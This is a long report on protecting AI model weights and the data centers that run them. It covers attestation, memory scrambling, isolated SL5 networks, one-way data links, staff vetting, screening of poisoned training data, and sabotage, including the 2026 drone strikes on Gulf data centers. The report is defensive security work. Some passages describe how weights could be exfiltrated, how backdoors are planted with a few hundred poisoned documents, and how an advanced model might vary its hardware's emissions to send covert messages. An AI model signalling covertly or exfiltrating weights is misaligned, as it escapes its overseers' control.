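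*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from single chips to a whole data center. Outsiders would get signed proofs from every component, footage from tamper-evident cameras, and records of who entered. A developer could then check a foreign site continuously and stop releasing keys if something looked wrong, so that servers that restarted afterward could no longer load the model. This would make a secret attack much harder, but it wouldn't stop a government willing to be detected, because weights already in memory would stay readable until the power went off. Aarne also notes that most of the technology exists only in pieces and lacks standards.

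None of this matters for the weights of an open model. Its operator can skip the key service and use TEEs only to protect customers' prompts and prove which model is answering. If a hospital runs an open model on rented machines abroad, someone with an interposer could still threaten its patients' records.

### What the SL5 Standard finds missing

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets stricter requirements for accelerators that hold covered models. The accelerator has to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or physically attacks the chip. The draft identifies several gaps in current products:

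- On Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the main processor. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection therefore weakens the GPU's as well. The standard wants the accelerator to control both itself.
- Commercial threat models leave out physical attacks, whereas the standard wants tamper protection around every part of the chip where readable data exists. The chip might, for example, erase its secrets when it detects tampering.
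- No current product prevents composition attacks, in which an intruder combines several approved operations to do something nobody approved.

Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another sends a block of memory to the user as an answer. Both are harmless in normal use, and the accelerator would accept them because they carry valid signatures. But an intruder who controls the order of operations could use the first to copy some weights and the second to send them out.

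The standard suggests two ways to prevent this. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the main processor. Or programmers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second method needs no help from chip makers. It works better for a finished model that repeats the same calculations than for a research team that writes new operations every week.

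Developers can't fix the hardware gaps quickly, since new security features take years to design into a chip. The draft recommends approaching chip makers while the architecture can still be changed. One of its open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for its target of 2028 or 2029.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

A developer that uses today's chips, or rents machines without confidential computing, can at least make stolen memory harder to use. Jain and colleagues designed the CloakLM software for this. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order, in long unbroken stretches of memory, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends.

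CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in 2-megabyte pages. The serving software works normally because it keeps a map of the pages, but a thief sees them shuffled. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity of the link between processor and accelerator with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone using that link to copy the memory.

The researchers tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, running on Nvidia L40S cards.

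| | Normal serving | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model rebuilt from copied memory in about 8 hours | up to 11 GB | none, even at 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB over the link | 45 seconds | more than 8 minutes |
| Extra loading time, 8-billion-parameter model | | 9 seconds |
| Extra loading time, 30-billion-parameter model | | 36 seconds |
| Time to reshuffle the pages | | 1.6 to 3 seconds |
| Effect on answering speed | | none measurable, if reshuffling is rare |

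The thief in this test rebuilt the model by trying different orders until one gave the right output. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

ways, so it's no surprise that the attack failed. A better thief wouldn't try orders at random. Neighboring parts of a weight matrix may share statistical patterns, and someone could use these to match pages like pieces of a jigsaw. The researchers didn't test an attack of this kind. CloakLM would probably do little for a private fine-tune of an open model, because the thief could compare each page with the public version and see where it belongs.

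The researchers also simulated a device listening on the link while a model loads, using software to emulate the traffic because a real attack would have required custom hardware. Without CloakLM, the eavesdropper recovered a small image-classification network perfectly. Shuffling alone cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing between the two possible answers.

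CloakLM depends on the server's operating system being secure, so an intruder who controls the operating system can read the map. A TEE is designed to protect against that intruder, so the two defend against different sets of attackers. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as a way to make theft harder. Its overhead is low enough to make it worth using alongside a TEE, but it shouldn't count as a substitute for one at SL4.

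### Hardware that only holds weights

*AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 research agenda, proposes a more radical solution called a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. It would accept prompts and return answers, but would have no command for reading out the weights. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that work on this principle, but those contain fairly simple chips, while a secure weight module would need something close to a full GPU.

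A trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on dozens of components, including drivers, firmware and the software that manages virtual machines, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. A simpler module would have no operating system or drivers. Its memory would have one area for weights and another for prompts and answers, connected by fixed wiring that can't carry weights across. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip performed an operation outside its short list. Engineers might even be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device can't leak weights through its normal interface, which isn't practical for a commercial GPU with billions of transistors.

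Nobody has built such a module. The agenda cites estimates that developing casings able to resist a leading state would alone take 18 months to 4 years, and it gives a timeline of several years for the complete module. The target is a performance loss below about 10 percent. The existing US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written to address such attackers.

Two practical problems could take longer to solve. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs several accelerators even with the newest chips, so either the casing would have to enclose a large, hot machine or many modules would have to exchange data over protected links. A chip that supports only a few operations may also be unable to run the next generation of models. Developers would hesitate to spend billions on modules that a new model design could make obsolete, so the first customers are more likely to be governments running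 a few copies of a sensitive model. The modules also wouldn't prevent distillation, even if they worked perfectly.

### If the encryption itself fails

All these designs except CloakLM's shuffling depend on cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

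A confidential inference system uses two kinds of cryptography. A symmetric cipher such as AES encrypts and decrypts the weights file with the same secret key. Public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves protect that key on its way to the TEE and sign the attestation. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The recommended remedy also suggests that the problem is in public-key methods, because NIST's post-quantum standards replace those methods and would not repair a broken AES.

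The announcement therefore gives no reason to think that anyone can decrypt a stolen weights file directly. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on AES. The attack applies to a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. It doesn't affect the version in use, which has ten rounds.

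The delivery of the key is a more realistic worry. Suppose a spy copies the encrypted weights today and records the messages in step 5. If the spy can break the public-key encryption in two years, the recording will reveal the key, and the key will open the file. The developer can't prevent this by changing the key, because the spy already has a copy locked with the old one. The US National Security Agency warned in its December advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that researchers expect the new attacks to improve.

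Weights lose value faster than most secrets, which limits the damage from delayed decryption. If open models catch up within four to eight months, a file that a spy decrypts after two years has little remaining value, apart from any private data the model memorized and any unpublished methods it reveals. A developer should still switch the key exchange to post-quantum methods early, since decryption might take much less than two years.

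Old recordings don't help an attacker forge a new attestation, so forgery becomes a danger only when someone can break the signatures quickly. But it may be harder to fix, because today's attestations usually rely on elliptic-curve signatures, and some chips have the keys that prove their identity built in at the factory. A software update can change how a server exchanges keys, but it may not be able to give an old chip a new kind of identity key. An operator ordering accelerators for a site that will run into the 2030s should ask whether the chips can sign attestations with a post-quantum method.

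## Isolated facilities for the most sensitive models

Weights are easier to protect when fewer people and machines can reach them. Two designs from 2026 restrict access as far as their designers think practical, to resist the most capable states. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes an isolated network in which a laboratory develops a model and uses it for its own research. RAND's secure inference data center is a building that only runs finished models and has very few connections to the outside.

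### The SL5 Standard's closed network

An SL5 network has an air gap, meaning that it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. A hacker who finds a flaw in the laboratory's software can't exploit it remotely. An attack has to come in with a person, a component or imported data, or through the walls and cables, and most of the standard deals with these routes.

The weights are kept inside this network in weight enclaves, where hardware limits outgoing data. Only systems that have to read the weights belong in an enclave, such as those for training, inference and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). Other users send prompts to the enclave and get answers back.

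If a researcher asks the model to try a new training method, the model writes the code inside the enclave, but the code runs elsewhere in the SL5 network, on a confined machine with few privileges. This keeps newly generated code, which may be faulty or malicious, away from the weights. Inside the enclave, a program runs only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so nobody can type a command that copies the weights and have it run immediately.

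Delays from testing and signing will hurt interpretability researchers most, because they often work by trying something on the weights, looking at the result and trying something else. If testing and signing take a day for each attempt, 20 attempts will take four working weeks instead of an afternoon.

The air gap also protects algorithmic insights, which are too small for the enclave's cap to stop. Researchers can share a new training method across the network because it has no electronic connection to the outside.

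An SL5 network can cover several sites, such as a remote data center and an office in San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different maker, following a National Security Agency principle called the "Rule of Two". If one device has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other still keeps the traffic secret. Using different makers doesn't help if both devices rely on the same broken mathematics, so an operator should check whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect either device.

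Two devices in a row also fail more often than one. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and the link stops when either fails, the link works

0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8 percent

of the time, and is down for about 17 hours a year. The link has to stop, because otherwise data would travel with one layer of encryption or none. Thiergart and colleagues list the design of suitable backups among their open questions.

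### Rooms built for secrets

All the network's equipment, including the terminals where people work, is located in "Red Zones". These follow the applicable parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information.

| Measure | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling that form a closed, soundproofed shell, normally without windows | Entry through gaps, listening and watching from outside |
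| Entrances with two interlocking doors | Following an authorized person in |
| Alarms and motion sensors, with a response in 5 or 15 minutes depending on how staff store the secrets | An intruder working undisturbed at night |
| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Equipment that a spy could turn into a bug |
| Radio shielding and filtered power | Recovering data from stray signals or changes in power use |
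| Hardened, alarmed conduits for the enclave's cables outside a Red Zone | Wiretaps, even on encrypted traffic |

Racks that process the protected weights get a second shield of their own, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels. That is a factor of

10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10 billion

in power. Since a radio signal in open space weakens with the square of the distance, the shield has about the same effect as moving the spy 100,000 times farther away. Thiergart and colleagues have an unusual second reason for it, which is that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions on purpose to send messages. They aren't sure that racks need the full 100 decibels when the room already has shielding.

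A Red Zone protects only what people do and say inside it. The recorder at OpenAI was in an executive conference room, so these rules would have helped only if the executives had met in a Red Zone.

### Staff and suppliers

The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. From SenL-3 up, employees have to report foreign contacts. From SenL-4 up, they also have to give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

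Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Researchers' terminals are in Red Zones too, so the rule, taken literally, would require a laboratory with 500 researchers to vet them all as if they were custodians of the weights, or to find enough custodians to escort them. At one escort for every five researchers, it would need 100 escorts. Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, so the next version of the draft should probably separate permission to work in a Red Zone from permission to handle the weights.

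Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval, including at least one custodian's. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. These two-person rules work well against a lone spy but less well against two. Suppose that a foreign service has recruited two of 50 custodians, and that software picks a random pair for each of three shifts a day. There are 1,225 possible pairs, so the chance that the two spies share at least one shift within a year is

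1 − (1 − 1/1,225)^1,095 = 59 percent

Even then, they would have to get past the signed-code rule and the outbound cap, or carry something out through the doors.

The supplier rules address equipment that arrives already compromised. The laboratory keeps a list of its suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do, buys from more than one where it can, and uses contracts to bind suppliers and their subcontractors to its security requirements. It inspects important parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, it tests a sample to check, for instance, that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

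Sampling is good at finding widespread tampering. If someone has altered 1 percent of 10,000 accelerators and the test can detect the change, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered accelerator. But an intelligence service would need to alter only a few, and if it altered five, the same sample would have only a 14 percent chance of including one. Choosing suppliers carefully therefore matters more than the final inspection.

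### RAND's single-purpose site

RAND's design protects an already trained model, so it can leave out everything that only a research laboratory needs. It divides the site into separate parts that exchange only what they must. Some of these parts are connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow.

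The design also uses formally verified protocols for messages between its parts. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program follows its specification for every possible input. Testing can't try every input, since even a 1,000-byte message has about 10^2,408 possible values.

Here is one way a site built from these parts could handle an intelligence analyst's question:

1. The analyst's software puts the question into a fixed format, such as plain text of limited length, and signs it.
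2. A diode carries it into the site's entry section. Nothing can come back along this fiber, not even a confirmation that the message arrived, so the sender adds spare data for correcting errors.
3. The entry section checks the signature, length and format, and passes on only the text.
4. The section that holds the weights runs the model. It has no other connection.
5. An exit section checks the answer's length and format, pads it to a standard size and holds it until the next scheduled sending time.
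6. A second diode carries the answer to the analyst.

Diodes alone wouldn't keep the weights in. The outgoing diode would carry stolen weights just as well as answers, so the exit section has to limit what it sends. An intruder who has taken over the model's machines could also still receive instructions hidden in questions and send out stolen data hidden in answers. But the diodes leave the designers fewer parts to get right. Because no data can leave through the entry fiber and no commands can come in through the exit fiber, the engineers can concentrate on two small checking programs.

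A proof about those programs can show that the entry section never accepts a badly formed message, but a well-formed question may still trick the model into giving a harmful or misleading answer.

RAND recommends isolated facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It concludes that operators can build them today with proven technologies, and suggests starting with detailed design and prototypes. Using proven components doesn't establish that a complete site would be secure. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the most important areas for further work, which suggests that it isn't yet routine for AI systems.

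Comer and Young designed their factory-like site by listing the steps a generic data center performs and cutting every one they could do without. The resulting site has no networking, tolerates delays and runs only intermittently. If RAND's sites work this way, emergency response is a slightly surprising use for them, because they would be better at planning evacuation routes before a storm than at directing ambulances during it.

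### What users give up

| | SL5 Standard | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Users | The laboratory's own staff, in Red Zones | National security, emergency response and pilot users |
| Outside connection | None | Limited, with one-way links |
| New software | Frequent outside the enclaves, tested and signed inside them | Rare |
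| Main loss for users | Internet access, wireless devices and work from home | Fast conversation, online tools and frequent updates |

The delays in a site like RAND's would matter most for agents, which work by taking a step, looking at the result and choosing the next. Suppose a question and its answer take 10 minutes to pass through the checks. Someone who wants a report analyzed would hardly mind. An agent that has to consult an outside system 200 times would spend

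200 × 10 minutes = 2,000 minutes

or 33 hours, just waiting. The site could hold copies of the databases that the agent needs, but someone would have to bring in every update through the same controls.

Neither design yet suits a closed frontier model with millions of customers. Under the SL5 Standard, the network "contains no publicly accessible system components", which rules out such a service. RAND's design allows outside users, but a mass-market service also accepts files and pictures from strangers, answers in seconds and lets the model search the web. Each feature would need more code at the boundary, and all of that code would need a new proof. A popular service also needs copies of the model in many places and frequent software changes, while RAND's security depends on special buildings and unchanging software.

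Thiergart and colleagues expect this conflict to matter less as laboratories automate AI research, because the best models will then be valued increasingly for internal research and less for revenue from customers. If they are right, keeping such a model from the public would cost the developer relatively little, but a developer that depends on selling access to its best model can't rely on that yet.

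### Options in between

The simplest compromise is to keep the most capable model in an isolated network and sell access to a weaker one. The SL5 Standard allows lower-risk models to run outside the weight enclaves, and a developer could go further by putting them on ordinary servers outside the SL5 network. The public model would still need the level of security its capabilities require. This arrangement helps only while the isolated model is clearly more capable than the public one, because otherwise a thief could get the same capabilities more easily from the public service.

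A developer could also give a weight enclave one narrow connection to customers. The enclave would lose its air gap but keep the single building, the signed code and the capped text output. It wouldn't meet SL5, but an intruder would have far fewer ways to reach the weights than in a normal cluster. It could serve a limited number of businesses that need only text.

That connection would need protection against hidden signals. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes information hidden in the timing of messages, in the electrical or optical signal, and in the addressing data attached to each packet. Passive splitters copy the light in every fiber that enters or leaves, so an auditor can later check the traffic. They want to verify international agreements on AI, where neither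 side trusts the other's processors, but a developer worried about a compromised server has much the same problem. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which a developer could afford.

An existing building might be good enough for some purposes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) also concerns international agreements, and looks at blocking the unintended signals that would let data bypass taps on the network cables. The taps work only if they catch nearly all communication. A developer that mainly wants to keep large weights in can accept more leakage than that. A hidden channel that carries 5 kilobits a second would take

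70 billion × 8 bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 112 million seconds

or about three and a half years, to leak a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits. The same channel would leak a 256-bit encryption key in a twentieth of a second, so a retrofitted site should keep its keys in separate hardware.

Some customers want isolation to protect their own data. NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which a closed model runs on the customer's premises inside a trusted execution environment. The developer keeps control of the weights, and the customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what the system logs. This gives a bank or ministry much of the privacy of an isolated site. But it puts the encrypted weights in a building that the developer doesn't guard, so it is a poor choice for a model that a capable state wants to steal.

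For customers like these, an open-weight model is often the easier solution. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI over cloud services on grounds of security, privacy and control over data, in uses that include military strategy. A military staff could download Kimi K3 once, verify the file and run it in a room with no outside connection. They would still have to protect their own secrets, but they wouldn't need a weight enclave or a cap to protect the model. The drawback is that open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones.

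Trials should show which of these compromises people can work with. According to MATS, a research training program, Thiergart's group is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier laboratories. The data centers are meant for the laboratories' core internal operations.

### Questions the SL5 Standard leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading intelligence service. A company can check public records and interview references, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files. Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must also disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, and the candidate can request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, testified to the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign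 influence because nobody wants to hand a counterintelligence assessment to its subject, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, tells the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting employees. The agencies could give a company a recommendation without sharing the sensitive information behind it. This would solve the company's problem, but an employee whom the government rejects might never learn why or get a chance to correct a mistake.

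Shutting out foreigners would be simpler but could exclude many leading researchers. As of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure cited in a Just Security article. The article instead recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, and reserving the deepest checks for the few who could move weights or disable safeguards. The draft SL5 Standard's five levels fit that approach, but it does not specify how to screen people from other countries to an equal standard.

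The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that its rooms meet the rules, but leaves open whether this certification would be credible. A company that has spent billions on a site has a motive to certify it. Government inspectors who already approve classified rooms would be more credible, if their agencies agreed to do the work.

Another question is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with two encryptors. The government has stronger devices of its own, which a laboratory might get with official cooperation. A laboratory can also avoid sending the most valuable data over links at all, by extending the draft's rule that large transfers of weights go on encrypted drives. A van that delivers 100 terabytes in 12 hours averages

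100 terabytes ÷ 43,200 seconds = 2.3 gigabytes per second

The 12-hour wait is a problem because training normally combines the results from all the machines after every step, often within seconds. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning (training a model on its own graded attempts) in which sites work separately all day and combine their results by courier each night. Nobody has shown that this would train a leading model efficiently. A laboratory that fits all its training into one building avoids the wait.

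Incoming data is the hardest problem. Training text, code and documents can all contain material designed to corrupt a model or make it disobey, and an air gap doesn't help once staff have carried that material across. The standard requires a physically separate staging area, where software screens everything and people review what it flags. If too much is flagged, the company may review only a sample. If a laboratory imported 10 million documents a day and the software flagged 0.1 percent of them, there would be 10,000 to review. At five minutes each, that would take about 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts.

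The software will also miss some attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in fairly small models. A filter that catches 99 percent of malicious documents would let 250 through if the attacker planted 25,000. The 24,750 it caught should alert the laboratory, so a careful attacker would look for a kind of document the filter misses. The draft therefore calls for companies to keep samples of the attacks they catch, and to record which version of the filter screened each document so they can rescreen old data when the filter improves.

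A site that runs only finished models has less to screen, because it takes in no training data. It still has to check prompts and new versions of the model. A backdoor planted during training would arrive with the weights, so the operator of a site like RAND's has to trust the laboratory that trained the model or hold that laboratory to the same rules for incoming data.

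## Guarding against sabotage and physical attack

A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent sabotage, because an attacker can stop a service, wreck its machines or corrupt its answers without taking any data out. Sabotage threatens every operator, including those that run only open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and have no secret model to steal. IAPS warns that states such as China and Russia may try to sabotage AI systems that a rival's military, industry or infrastructure depends on.

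| Aim | What the attacker goes for | How it shows | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the service | Power, cooling, network links, management controllers, floods of costly requests | Immediately | Backup power, token limits, spare capacity at other sites |
| Damaging equipment | Buildings, transformers, chillers, accelerators, firmware | Immediately after a fire, perhaps months later if heat has worn out the chips | Automatic shutdown, spare parts, distance between sites |
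| Altering results unnoticed | Weights in memory, firmware, the accelerators' arithmetic | Possibly never | Repeated hash checks, recomputing answers on separate machines |

### Power and cooling

Nearly all the electricity that accelerators use turns into heat. Suppose that a rack draws 120 kilowatts and a loop holding 100 liters of water cools it. If the chiller stops and the rack keeps running, the water warms by

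120,000 watts ÷ (100 kg × 4,186 joules per kg per °C) = 0.29 °C per second

or 20 °C in about 70 seconds. No technician can react that fast, so the machines have to shut themselves down. An attacker who only wants an outage can stop there. To destroy the machines, the attacker also has to defeat the shutdown.

An intruder could damage servers through their management processors. Guo and Tomlinson note that these processors report temperature, power draw and fan speed, so an intruder who controls them could send normal readings while the hardware overheats. The best protection is a thermal cutoff wired directly to the power supply, so no network command can override it. Chillers, breakers and generators need similar physical limits, and their control systems should be on a network that neither customers nor the internet can reach.

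IAPS warns that attackers could also tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation. Customers may pose a threat too, and Guo and Tomlinson list malicious power and heat attacks among the risks of shared sites. A tenant with 10,000 accelerators that each draw 1 kilowatt could start and stop them all together, swinging the site's demand by 10 megawatts. The operator can prevent this by limiting how quickly any tenant's power use may change.

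SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes a ranking of ten risks by the security company Lava Labs. The company ranks compromised firmware first and insecure management controllers fourth, because attacks through them are hard to detect and can spread across a whole cluster. It ranks building systems sixth, because attacks on them are generally easier to notice and recover from. The lower rank is reasonable for hacking, but an attack with explosives can permanently damage the same equipment.

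### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Fortune (2026) reported that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a conflict.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power so that one failure doesn't spread. According to AWS's public status log (2026), objects struck a data center in one of the three UAE zones on the afternoon of March 1, "creating sparks and fire". The fire department cut power to the building and its backup generators. About 17 hours later a second UAE zone lost power, as did a zone in Bahrain. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that another had damaged one in Bahrain by landing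 nearby. The strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

Banking, payments and delivery apps across the region failed, according to Fortune. The disrupted services in the UAE included Amazon Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models. AWS's main storage service, designed to survive the loss of a zone, worked normally after the first strike but began to fail when the second zone went down. ClickHouse, a database company, had a full outage in the UAE because its clusters need a majority of their machines to agree before they accept new data, and they had lost two of their three zones.

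AWS's forecasts got steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | AWS's forecast for recovery |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Several hours |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Never, for data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones |

Bahrain did worse because a second zone there failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had moved by then, but MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) warned in early September that workloads still in Bahrain could not be moved or restored from backups. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reported that missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July. In mid-November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted.

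Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some workloads on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, but it isn't publicly known whether the strikes affected them. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew what the data centers were running. It suggests that Iran may also have wanted to impose economic costs and disrupt daily life, aims that don't depend on what a particular site does. Operators therefore can't assume that harmless work will protect a site from attack.

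### What other sites did afterwards

AWS told customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia. ClickHouse moved its customers out of the UAE region and stopped offering it. The UAE began to revise its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). It would build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single ten-square-mile site near Abu Dhabi (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). The government was also considering putting parts of the project underground (Warner, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, 2026). OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by September (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

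Building a data center underground protects its computers better than the service they provide. A 5-gigawatt project has to get rid of almost 5 gigawatts of heat, so much of its cooling equipment has to stay at the surface, as do the power lines that feed it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that reinforced buildings, underground halls, drone jamming and air defenses are all available, but that they are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

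Insurance is also a problem. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quoted a question about who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can take out. Just Security's cost estimate assumes an annual war premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending, or $100 million for such a site. At that price, an insurer would lose money on average if the annual chance of total loss were above 1 in 200, and the risk in the Gulf after 2026 looks higher than that.

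### Secrecy against resilience

The operator of an open-weight model can spread out instead of digging in. Suppose that an ordinary site has a 10 percent chance of going down for good in a given year. Two such sites both go down

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

of the time, so together they keep the service alive as reliably as one fortress with a 1 percent chance of failure.

The developer of a secret model can copy it to more sites as well, but each one gives thieves another chance. If d is the chance that a site goes down and t is the chance that someone steals the weights from it, then for n independent sites

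chance that at least one survives = 1 − dⁿ

chance that at least one leaks = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of 10 percent for d and 5 percent for t.

| Sites | At least one survives | At least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 14% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 23% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 40% |

Going from one site to two raises the chance of survival by 9 points and the risk of a leak by about 5. A third site raises the chance of survival by less than 1 more point and the risk of a leak by another 4.5. With these numbers, a developer that considers a theft more than about twice as bad as a total outage should have only one site. For an open model, the leak risk in the last column is zero, so the only drawback of extra sites is their cost.

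The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that sites fail independently. If three zones each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, at least two would fail in only 2.8 percent of years. In the UAE, two failed within a day because the same enemy was attacking both. A shared software fault can have the same effect. AWS traced a large outage in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025 to a hidden defect in an automated system that manages network addresses. If a war or a bad update has a 2 percent chance each year of taking down every site, the chance of survival can't exceed 98 percent, however many sites there are. Sites in different countries with staggered software updates give more protection than a larger number close together.

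The risks of theft at different sites are also correlated, which partly helps the developer. When ten sites share the same software and administrators, one flaw may expose all of them or none, so the chance of a leak is closer to the 5 percent for a single site than to the 40 percent for ten independent ones. It is still above 5 percent, because each site has its own technicians and guards whom a spy could recruit.

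The values of d and t also depend on n. An enemy with 20 drones can send only two to each of ten sites, but can send all 20 if there is one site. So a developer that keeps its model in one building to prevent theft makes that building a better target for saboteurs, and has to spend more on walls and air defense as well as locks.

Then there is spare capacity. To survive the loss of one of n equal sites, an operator needs this much more hardware than its customers use:

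extra capacity = 1 ÷ (n − 1)

If a workload is spread evenly across ten sites, losing one raises the load on each of the others by 11 percent. The increase is 50 percent with three sites and 100 percent with two. During the Gulf outage, AWS warned that new machines were slow to start because of demand in the surviving zones. The experts Axios consulted think the Pentagon and other US security agencies also have little spare capacity to replace what they lose, particularly in wartime.

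A developer can make the choice easier by protecting the model and the service separately. It can store an encrypted copy of the weights in one vault and the key in another, which protects the model from a missile strike without the need for another running site. If the main site goes down, customers can use a less capable model elsewhere until the site recovers. Operators of open models can usually download the weights again, but not their customers' fine-tunes, documents and records. Those need backups in another region, which saved most of AWS's Gulf customers.

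### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They reasoned that a state with a commanding lead in AI might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of the AI. Either would be a disaster for the rivals, so they have good reason to stop the leader first. Rivals also have the means to do so, from spying and covert tampering with training runs to attacks on power plants and, finally, missile strikes on the data centers. Since every state knows this, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance undisturbed, and each has reason to hold back. The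 three thought that states were already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they recommended that governments spell out the steps of escalation, build data centers far from cities and let rivals verify what the sites are used for.

A threat only deters if both sides know what triggers it, and this one has no obvious trigger. AI research advances gradually and mostly in secret, unlike a missile launch, which is visible within minutes. A nervous government might strike a project that was years from success, or wait until it was too late.

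Sabotage may also achieve too little. If a strike destroys 20 percent of a developer's accelerators, a four-month training run takes

4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 months

on the rest. Stopping the project would take repeated attacks, and bombing data centers inside a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the doctrine is supposed to prevent. The leader may doubt that anyone would really do it.

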